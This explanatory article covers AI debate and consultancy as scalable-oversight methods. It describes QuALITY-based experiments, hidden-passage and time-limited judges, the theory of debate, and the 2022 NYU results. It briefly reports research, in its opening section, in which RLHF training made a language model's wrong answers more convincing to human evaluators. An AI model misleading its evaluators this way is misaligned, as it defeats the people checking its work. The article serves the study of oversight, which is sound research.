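# Hidden passages and time limits in debate and consultancy experiments

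## Debate, consultancy and the reading test they share

AI debate is a proposed way for a person or a weaker AI model to supervise an AI system that knows more or reasons better. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not reliably answer it alone decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to mark directly. Testing the idea requires a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and many experimenters have created one by restricting an ordinary reader's access to a text. The debaters read a whole story, while the judge either sees only the passages they quote or has a short time to look at the story. Debate has mostly helped judges who cannot look at the story themselves, but it has not helped judges who skim it under a time limit. Both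 kinds of experiment took their questions from the same reading test.

Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings. This works when people can judge an output by looking at it. In Irving and colleagues' example, a person who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. It stops working once an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, because the model is then rewarded for whatever looks right. This problem already arises with AI agents that work on their own, whose output *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as very difficult for even a human expert to judge directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

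There is direct evidence that the worry is more than theoretical. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train a small language model that answered questions about stories and argued for its answers. They then gave paid evaluators three minutes with each story, answer and argument. The training barely made the model more accurate, but it made the wrong answers much more convincing. Evaluators had accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and accepted 65.1% after it. (That was with a reward model built from ratings on the same task. With a general-purpose reward model the rise was about as large, from 46.7% to 70.2%.)

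### A round of debate

In the original proposal, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever counts against the other's answer. The hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the proposal leaves for experiments to test.

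Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned this into a procedure for human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, and human judges. It goes like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for the answer that chance has assigned, without seeing the other's statement. A speech may run to 750 characters, and up to 250 of those may be quotation from the story. The software highlights these verified quotes, so the judge knows they are word for word even when nothing else in the speech is trustworthy.
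3. The judge sees both speeches together, comments or asks questions, and revises the probabilities.
4. The judge either stops, which makes the current probabilities final, or accepts a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters speak one after the other.

The software releases the two speeches together because debaters defending a wrong answer often took longer to write, and a judge could have taken the delay as a sign that their answer was wrong.

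The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who ends with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who ends with 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Overconfidence can therefore lower the score sharply, and continuing makes sense only while another round seems likely to improve the verdict. Without the deduction, the judge could keep asking for rounds until the debaters had quoted the entire story, and would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

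Studies that use language models as debaters usually simplify this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. In the basic version, the judge says nothing until the end, when it reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

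### A round of consultancy

Experimenters use consultancy to find out what the second debater adds. The judge still sees two possible answers but hears from only one expert, the consultant, who is assigned one of them to defend. Michael and colleagues had the consultant and the judge alternate, with the judge asking questions and again deciding when to stop. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per speech, including 500 of quotation. This was double a debater's allowance, so that a round could contain the same amount of argument and evidence under either protocol.

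The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case of RLHF. If the people rating a model cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training pushes the model towards sounding truthful whether or not it is, and the rater ends up talking to an expert who may be arguing skilfully for something false. Consultancy creates this situation deliberately. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with ordinary RLHF may well be right more than half the time, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think the 50/50 split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. It is still a common baseline for debate, including in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger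 Models* (2026).

Another reason for the split is that it prevents a judge from scoring above chance by always agreeing with the consultant. Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and average the judge's accuracy over the two runs. A judge who always agrees gets one run right and the other wrong, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. Any score above 50% must then come from the judge's ability to tell a good case from a bad one. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without providing any supervision. Julian Michael made this argument in a reply to the post that introduced the main alternative, open consultancy.

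In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, describes a training method in which the consultant picks an answer and argues for it, the judge estimates how likely it is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the consultant's reward. After training, the consultant's choice is taken as the answer. Roger argues that even a consultant with bad intentions will learn to choose the right answer, provided that the best case for it convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one. A commenter on the post doubted that this condition holds where it matters. The commenter argued that a non-expert who hears only one side might find a proof that √3 is rational as acceptable as a proof that it is irrational, and that debate lets the judge compare the two. Roger also notes that open consultancy closely resembles RLHF as developers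 practise it, which makes it the more realistic of the two baselines, though it is harder to interpret.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without any training. From their ordinary consultancy runs, they kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model chose when it answered the question directly. On the tasks that came with a source article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would therefore have scored 88%, so the baseline for open-consultancy accuracy on these tasks is 88% instead of 50%.

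### The reading test

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test language models. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Their average length is 5,159 tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model processes), which people sometimes misreport as 5,000 words. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, the free online library, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Writers read each text in full and then wrote questions with four options. Many of the questions are about why something happened or how a character feels, so searching the text for a name is little help in answering them.

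Two groups of annotators then answered every question. The untimed annotators, three or five per question, read the whole text first and had no time limit. They usually took 50 to 60 minutes for a text and its 20 questions. The timed annotators, five per question, read the question and options, pressed a button, and had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared and they had 5 more seconds to answer, which gives the "45 seconds" that later papers refer to.

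The HARD subset contains the questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong. It holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half the total. Pang and colleagues paid the writers bonuses for questions that ended up there. They also checked that the questions were fair by giving a sample to new readers with no time limit. A majority vote of three of these readers was right on 93.5% of the whole sample and on 89.1% of its HARD questions.

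A question is "hard" here if a person could not find the answer by skimming for 40 seconds. It does not necessarily require a long chain of thought, or even a large part of the text. When untimed annotators rated how much of the passage a question needed, they chose "at least a third" or more only slightly more often for HARD questions (26.1% of the time) than for the other questions (21.7%).

The time limit therefore affects even experiments in which judges never skim the story. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges completely, yet drew all their questions from HARD. Khan and colleagues hid it too, and kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and fewer than half of the timed annotators had. When judges may skim the story, this filter removes questions that a quick search would settle. Judges who cannot see the story at all are no more able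 to answer an easy question about it than a hard one, but the filter still makes the argument less trivial. Khan and colleagues wanted questions difficult enough to produce a real debate. Both teams also used the untimed annotators' ratings to screen out questions that seemed to need only a sentence or two of context, which Michael and colleagues feared a debater could settle with a single quote.

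### Two options instead of four

Two debaters can defend only two answers, and one must be correct so that the judge has a right answer to choose. For the wrong answer, Michael et al. and Khan et al. both use the "best distractor", the incorrect option that untimed annotators most often named as the most tempting.

Khan and colleagues found that language models assigned an indefensible answer often conceded, presumably because their training had rewarded honesty. If one side concedes, the judge gets the question right without having to weigh competing arguments, and the accuracy figure overstates how well the protocol works. A long story usually contains some lines that seem to support the best distractor, the most plausible wrong answer, so the debater defending it has evidence to quote. Kenton and colleagues instead paired the right answer with a wrong option drawn at random, so the wrong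 side in their debates probably had a weaker case on average.

Cutting four options to two also raises the score for blind guessing from 25% to 50%. Pang and colleagues' 89.1% comes from four-option questions, so it is not strictly comparable with the accuracies in debate experiments.

### How much of the gap a protocol closes

A judge's accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without two comparison figures. The unaided baseline is the judge's accuracy without a debater or consultant. If the judge has no access to the story, this should be near 50%, and a much higher figure would suggest that the story was in a model judge's training data. The full-text ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who can read the whole story without a time limit. Khan and colleagues call the judges in these two conditions "naive" and "expert", while Kenton and colleagues call the conditions question answering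 without and with the article.

Experimenters find the ceiling in different ways. Khan and colleagues measured it for model judges by giving them the text, and got 92.5%. They ran no such test for their human judges, and instead used Pang and colleagues' 89% as a likely lower bound. Michael and colleagues also arrived at about 92.5%, but this is a coincidence, because they estimated it from surveys in which debaters rated whether the official answer to each question was correct.

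With both numbers in hand, one can ask what share of the distance between them a protocol covers. Khan and colleagues call this the "performance gap recovered", a measure they took from earlier work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervision:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (ceiling − unaided)

Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48% unaided, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% with the text. Debate therefore added 27.6 points out of a possible 44.5:

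(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 0.62

So debate recovered about 62% of what the judge lost by not having the story. Khan and colleagues give a rounder figure of 60%. A value of 0% would mean the debate didn't help, and 100% would mean it helped as much as reading the story. The value is negative if the judge does worse after the debate than alone.

The measure is stable here because the gap is wide. When the unaided judge is already close to the ceiling, the denominator is small, and a point or two of noise can change the result a lot. With a gap of 5 points, a 2-point gain counts as 40%. The formula also needs a ceiling, and there is none when judge and debaters all see the same mathematics problem, because there is no hidden text to give the judge. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues compare debate only with consultancy and the unaided baseline.

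## Missing facts, limited reasoning and limited time

Someone who has never read a story and someone who can't solve a mathematics problem will both judge badly on their own. The first needs facts, while the second already has them and needs to think further or be shown the result of someone else's thinking.

A judge who can't answer a question has an information gap if a perfect reasoner with unlimited time and the same knowledge couldn't answer it either. Only more facts would close that gap. If the perfect reasoner could answer, the judge has a reasoning gap, which more thought about the same facts would close. Formally, a judge has an information gap when at least two states of the world fit everything the judge knows and the right answer differs between them. For questions about fiction, the perfect reasoner only has to be confident in an answer, because a story seldom proves anything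 about a character's motives.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about whether an alien ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its own masters or to bounty hunters. Someone who hasn't read the story lacks the information to answer, however long they think about it, because an author could have written it either way.

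Anyone who can divide has every fact needed to see that 8051 is not prime, but most people won't see it. The routine method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first 22 primes all fail before 83 works. Noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7² is faster. Once somebody mentions 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms that 8051 is composite.

A judge with limited reasoning can check the answer "83 × 97" by multiplying, without trusting the debater who gives it. But when a judge who can't read the story is told that it never mentions bounty hunters, no amount of thought would expose a lie. That judge needs something to trust, such as verified quotes. Irving and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. If nobody ever reveals it, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether it landed heads or tails.

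### A judge with limited computation

The 2018 proposal already included both kinds of judge. Its theory deals with a judge whose reasoning is limited. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and ask which questions it can settle with different amounts of help.

Alone, such a judge can settle the questions in the class called P. With one debater supplying evidence, it can settle those in NP, where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. The factors 83 and 97 are evidence of this kind. (Mathematicians know fast ways to test for primes, so the example only illustrates the form.)

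A second debater helps when there is no such evidence to show. Suppose Alice says, correctly, that 8053 is prime. She has no factor to point to, but Bob would win by naming one, and if a capable Bob can't, the judge has good reason to believe her. In symbols, Alice should win on question *q* when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *H* is the judge, *x* is Alice's statement and *y* is Bob's reply. The formula means that Alice can make a statement for which the judge rules in her favour whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the correct answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

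Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Say Alice claims that there are 1,029 primes up to 8,192, when there are really 1,028. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice states how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total.
2. Since the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob says which.
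3. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a false part, and so on.
4. After 13 halvings a single number is left, and Alice is saying something false about it, perhaps that 8051 is prime. The judge checks that one number.

Counting directly would have meant checking 8,192 numbers. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes *n* halvings. Nobody withholds facts from the judge, and the debaters contribute only computation. The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so that Bob always knows which half is false. Obfuscated arguments threaten that assumption because neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find the flaw in them.

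### A judge who sees six pixels

The experiment in the same paper has a different kind of judge. AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues had no debaters who could out-reason a human judge. Instead, they gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't see, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its non-black pixels, picked at random. The two debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, one of them truthfully, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge had four or six. A debater couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose a misleading one. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. A search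 program played both debaters, with full access to the judge's network, and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the first and last columns, which flatter debate somewhat. With random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, but once both debaters have committed themselves it chooses between two. The middle column is closer to a like-for-like comparison, because there the judge chooses among all ten and any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar. On that comparison debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, where the usual comparison gives 37 and 29.5. (In fairness, the committed liar also got some help: the experimenters played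 a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded.)

The debaters narrowed the judge's information gap by choosing which pixels it saw. The judge did better because those pixels were more useful. Its network stayed the same, so it had not become better at interpreting them.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may talk freely, but can each reveal only one pixel to the judge. For example, Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and they go on until they disagree about one pixel, which she reveals. The judge also has to do some reasoning here, to see why grass would continue. In informal play, the honest debater usually won.

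Hidden information is a substitute for better reasoning, but a hidden story is also a fair small-scale model of questions that involve more material than a person could look at. Irving and colleagues expected some real questions to be of this kind, involving, for example, a 10-gigapixel image of the sky or the whole internet. Their announcement of the work describes the full image in their experiment as standing in for "information beyond human scale".

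### Three ways to make the judge weaker

By 2023 language models could argue in prose, and experimenters had a choice. Khan and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | How the debaters differ from the judge | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-asymmetric | They have information that the judge lacks | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with the story hidden from the judge | Consultancy |
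| Capability-asymmetric | They are a stronger model | GPT-4-Turbo debating, GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | The judge model alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
| Symmetric | They don't | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, all with the same information | The same model alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |

Khan and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. They chose this information-asymmetric setting partly because it was the only one in which debate worked reliably in their trials with the models of the time. They also wanted the judge to have to rely on the debaters, since a judge with the same information can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the story meant they could use the most capable model available as the judge. They acknowledge that better access to information is "only one way" in which future models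 may be stronger than the people supervising them.

Hiding the story creates a clean information gap, at least at the start. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, which also hid the story, judges had almost nothing to reason from at first, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But the judges were ordinary competent readers, and Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how their result would apply to differences in reasoning skill.

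The capability-asymmetric regime usually doesn't isolate the reasoning gap, because a stronger model tends to know more as well. Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided giving their debaters privileged information. Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and the judges were weaker models or people without expertise in the subject. But one of their questions is whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and a judge who doesn't know the history can't work that out by reasoning. Carro and colleagues used benchmark rankings to pick debaters stronger than their judges, and these rankings don't separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning. They regard the breadth of this measure as an advantage, since it also covers abilities such as persuasion. The measure probably gives a realistic picture of how a superior AI would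 differ from its supervisor, but its breadth makes it hard to tell which gap a debate has closed.

The symmetric regime has neither kind of gap, so debate is instead a way to get a model to think for longer.

### What a time limit restricts

Experiments that let the judge skim the whole story under a time limit don't fit neatly into any of these regimes. In these experiments, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University, which built the QuALITY reading test, intended reading time to stand in for expertise. Someone who has spent 20 minutes on a story counts as the expert, and someone who has had a minute or two counts as the non-expert. The arguments are supposed to make up for the non-expert's shorter reading time.

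A time limit leaves less time for both reading and reasoning, even when the judge has the entire story on the screen, because people have to read before they can think about what they have read. To estimate the effect on reading, suppose a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes, or 250 words a minute. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) allowed 90 seconds in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and five minutes in their two-turn study. The table compares these limits with the 40 seconds that QuALITY's timed annotators had. It also includes the quotes from the debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran between people, with the percentages quoted converted to a 5,000-word story.

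| Judge's access to the story | Words | Share of the story |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds to skim | 167 | 3.3% |
| 90 seconds to skim | 375 | 7.5% |
| 5 minutes to skim | 1,250 | 25% |
| Quotes only, debate | 175 | 3.5% |
| Quotes only, consultancy | 290 | 5.8% |

A judge with 90 seconds can read about twice as much of the story as a judge in a hidden-passage debate saw, and even a judge with five minutes misses three quarters of the story.

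These figures are rough. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) puts the reading time at 15 to 30 minutes, in which case a judge could read 17% to 33% of a story in five minutes. Judges who skim or search for a keyword can also cover more text than this. But judges had to read the arguments within the 90 seconds as well. These could run to 500 characters for each side, and reading two of that length would take around 45 seconds at the same speed. The median judge who saw arguments in the single-turn study finished in 57 seconds, without using all the time allowed. When Parrish and colleagues piloted the two-turn version, their better judges could look at the story for up to five minutes after reading the arguments. The median response took 117 seconds, enough to read about 10% of the story.

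A judge who only has time to skim the passage is partly a judge with missing facts, and the experimenters' reasons for the time limits support this. Parrish and colleagues chose 90 seconds so that judges couldn't simply read the passage and find the answer. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants questioned an AI assistant about the story instead of judging a debate. They write that the five-minute limit "forces them to rely on the model to gather relevant information".

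Much of a skimmer's difficulty may be in finding the right passage. Pang and colleagues report that QuALITY's untimed annotators rated 81.3% of the HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. A judge who knew which paragraphs to read could read a couple of them within 90 seconds. A judge who spent that time on the wrong 375 words would lack the necessary facts, even with perfect reasoning.

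Judges in the single-turn study could only skim the story, but they could click on a quoted snippet to scroll to that point and see what came before and after it. A judge in a hidden-passage experiment sees only the quotes, so they depend on the opposing debater to say when a quote means something different in context.

A time limit also handicaps some people more than others. Bowman and colleagues had five people answer four-option QuALITY questions alone under the five-minute limit. Four averaged 49%, while the fifth scored 89%. The researchers left the fifth out of the results because the experiment needed participants who lacked something the model could provide. Hiding the story, by contrast, handicaps fast and slow readers equally.

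In theory, a judge can read very little without being at a disadvantage. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge has to read from the question and the debate together. For example, a computation might have *s* simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one step that is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits, which are the step's two inputs and Alice's result. For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

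But this works because one wrong step settles the matter and the judge can see the error by looking at that step alone. Questions about stories can rarely be broken down this way. One question in the single-turn study asks what showed a space pilot's humility. The two sides quote evidence from a conversation in a bar, the pilot's thoughts about money and his reaction to a gold watch, and no single line refutes either answer.

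### What a purer test would need

To test a reasoning gap alone, an experimenter must first give the judge the facts, either by allowing unlimited time to read the whole text or by using a text short enough to read in full. The inference must still be hard after the judge has read the text. This rules out most of QuALITY, because readers with unlimited time answer most of even the HARD questions correctly, so a debate can add little once the judge has read the story.

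A short text doesn't remove the information gap if the question also depends on outside knowledge. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's debate research, describes a harder set of questions called GPQA, written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Each question is only a few lines long, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. His example involves a chemical reaction with a bright yellow product. A chemist might know from laboratory work what the colour signifies, but an outsider might never find it written down. A judge from another field therefore has an information gap and very likely a reasoning gap too. Arithmetic, logic puzzles and short computer programs with a bug come closer to isolating the reasoning gap, provided that the judge knows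 the rules.

Even a test like that might not cover everything the 2018 theory does. In the research programme that Bowman describes, the judge should reach a confident verdict only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument for it. If the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, he says, "we're stuck", and he notes that the original proposal was aimed at such cases. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge never sees the whole count, only the one chain of halvings that the debaters chose to dispute.

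## Experiments that let judges skim the passage under a time limit

Samuel Bowman's group ran two time-limited debate experiments in 2022, one with a single argument for each answer and one that added counter-arguments. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either experiment. In a third experiment, at the AI company Anthropic, Bowman and other researchers let people question an AI assistant about the story instead, and their accuracy rose a great deal.

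### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. The writers read each story in full and then argued for one of two answers to each question, without seeing the opposing argument. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and had to be backed by one to three highlighted snippets of the story, each up to 250 characters. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose an incorrect one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

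The group used human writers because language models in early 2022 performed poorly on long texts. Skilled, well-paid people gave debate a better chance of working, so a failure would be stronger evidence against debate itself.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a short reading test. They could look at the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a 90-second timer that revealed the full story and whatever help they were getting. When the time ran out, both disappeared and the judges had 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer.

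Some judges got only the story, some got the story and the snippets, and some got the arguments as well. (Workers rotated through these conditions but never judged the same question twice.) Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to why they had picked the wrong answer:

| Why the wrong answer looked tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
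|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY's timed annotators often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| QuALITY's untimed annotators named it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

In all three groups, judges did best with snippets and no arguments. About half the questions belong in the last row, enough to bound the overall effects. Snippets added roughly 5 to 8 points. Adding arguments to the snippets then lowered scores by 2 or 3 points, which Parrish and colleagues describe as no clear effect. Judges with arguments still did better than judges with only the story, but they all had snippets too, so there is no reason to credit the arguments for that difference.

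Judges who only skimmed the passage scored between 65% and 69%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Untimed readers scored about 90%. Taking that as a rough ceiling, the snippets closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between skimming alone and untimed reading.

### What judges did with 90 seconds

A judge who was shown arguments could have more to read than 90 seconds allowed, even without opening the story. Two 500-character arguments and six 250-character snippets total 2,500 characters, or about 450 words, which take nearly 110 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Writers chose 2.4 snippets per argument on average, which at full length would bring the total to about 95 seconds.

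Most judges nevertheless answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with only the story, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. The arguments could take about 45 seconds to read but added three seconds to the median, so judges probably skimmed them or read them instead of the snippets and the story.

When Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards, 51 reported using the arguments. Another 21 had mistrusted and ignored them, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading. The remaining 19 gave answers that fitted neither description. Judges who ignored the arguments and judges who read them did not differ significantly in accuracy, but judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

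Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with more material supporting it. Among judges who saw arguments, each extra snippet for an answer raised the chance that they chose it by 4.2 percentage points, and every ten extra words of argument raised it by 1.2 points. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favoring longer arguments did not help judges choose correctly.

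Parrish and colleagues had some evidence on whether 90 seconds was too short. It came from a separate group of about 50 judges, who rated arguments while the writers were still producing them. These judges started with 60 seconds. Several complained that they couldn't get through the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for some questions and later tried 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and overall it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The gains from extra time were largest for judges who had only the story. If too little time to read the arguments had been the main problem, judges with arguments should have gained the most.

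That is decent evidence that the exact limit did not cause the result, but it covers a narrow range of limits. Reading the story takes far longer than 120 seconds, and Parrish and colleagues point out that people may rush as much with 120 seconds as with 60.

### Adding counter-arguments

In the single-turn study, a writer could misrepresent the story without anyone pointing it out to the judge. Parrish and colleagues therefore hired new writers for the two-turn study to write a counter-argument to each existing argument, with further snippets if they wanted.

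The question about the alien ship shows what the counter-arguments gave judges. The writer who first defended the wrong answer had argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives unharmed. A counter-argument writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's machine explaining that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers. But the correct argument also got a counter-argument, whose writer falsely called the argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent.

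This time the judges came from Upwork, and Parrish and colleagues selected them more carefully. They began with 32 people in a pilot, where each question required three judgments:

1. The judge read the snippets, with or without the first arguments, and gave a verdict. There was no time limit and no access to the story.
2. The judge saw the second round of material and gave another verdict, still without the story.
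3. The judge gave a final verdict after looking at the story for up to five minutes.

The first two steps amount to a small hidden-passage debate, and the third lets the same judge skim the story for the same question. Accuracy figures for each step would nearly allow a comparison of the two designs within one study, although the third verdict would benefit from everything the judge had already read. The paper gives only response times for these steps, with medians of 73, 56 and 117 seconds among the more accurate half of the judges.

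Those 16 judges went on to the two-turn study's main experiment, where they could see the story throughout. They made one judgment after the first round and another after the second, with five minutes for each, so they could spend up to ten minutes on a question, enough to read about half of a typical story. The researchers set the five-minute limit by adding the 75th-percentile times for the pilot's first and third judgments (101 and 195 seconds). Only judges in the single-turn study had 90 seconds, though Michael and colleagues later wrote that judges in both of the 2022 studies did.

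Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and positions further out meant greater confidence. Under the "simple" pay scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents, while a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if it was right and cost 60 cents if it was wrong. A judge who was 70% sure could expect full confidence to pay

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 24 cents

and so had good reason to answer. Judges turned out to be more confident than the researchers had expected, and several explained that they disliked looking indecisive or thought the point was to pick a side. The second scheme encouraged abstention. Abstaining now earned 20 cents, and a fully confident answer earned 45 cents or cost 55, so at 75% sure it paid no better than abstaining.

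The last column of the table leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were right.

| Pay scheme and judgment | Arguments shown? | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple, first | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple, second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
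| Simple, second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Encouraging abstention, first | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Encouraging abstention, first | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Encouraging abstention, second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Encouraging abstention, second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added. Judges with arguments were also confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. When the pay encouraged abstention, judges who answered did equally well with and without arguments.

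After Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions, none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment had only 16 judges, so it could easily have missed an effect of a point or two in either direction. But in every comparison in the table, the judges without arguments were either slightly more accurate than the judges with arguments or practically tied with them.

Under the second pay scheme, judges with arguments improved from 60.6% to 64.7% after reading the counter-arguments, but judges without arguments improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%. The gains more likely came from the extra time with the story and any new snippets, which made judges in both groups readier to answer, than from the counter-arguments.

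Badly written arguments don't seem to be the explanation either. The researchers read four of the stories and rated the arguments from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they couldn't think of a better one. First arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. About nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack.

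### How the researchers read the results in 2022

Parrish and colleagues did not consider their single-turn study strong evidence against debate in general. They mainly suspected that the two arguments needed to engage with each other, since a judge might not recognise a misleading argument until someone pointed out its flaws. In a blog post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman took the result as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate would be difficult to use in practice. He thought a single turn required an extremely careful judge, which was hard to get under a time limit.

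Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate before, replied to Bowman's post. She had tried debates about a short story and did not expect debate to work robustly on such questions. Her debaters often couldn't explain why they thought the text implied something, because their impression came from its style and word choice as well as from particular statements. The evidence might also be spread over many quotes that each prove little, and then an honest debater has to persuade the judge that they add up. Still, she guessed that the problem in the single-turn study was simply that the debate was too short.

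Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate in 2018, strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, though he expected that they might have to become quite complicated. He thought it would be a significant discovery about debate or human reasoning if they couldn't.

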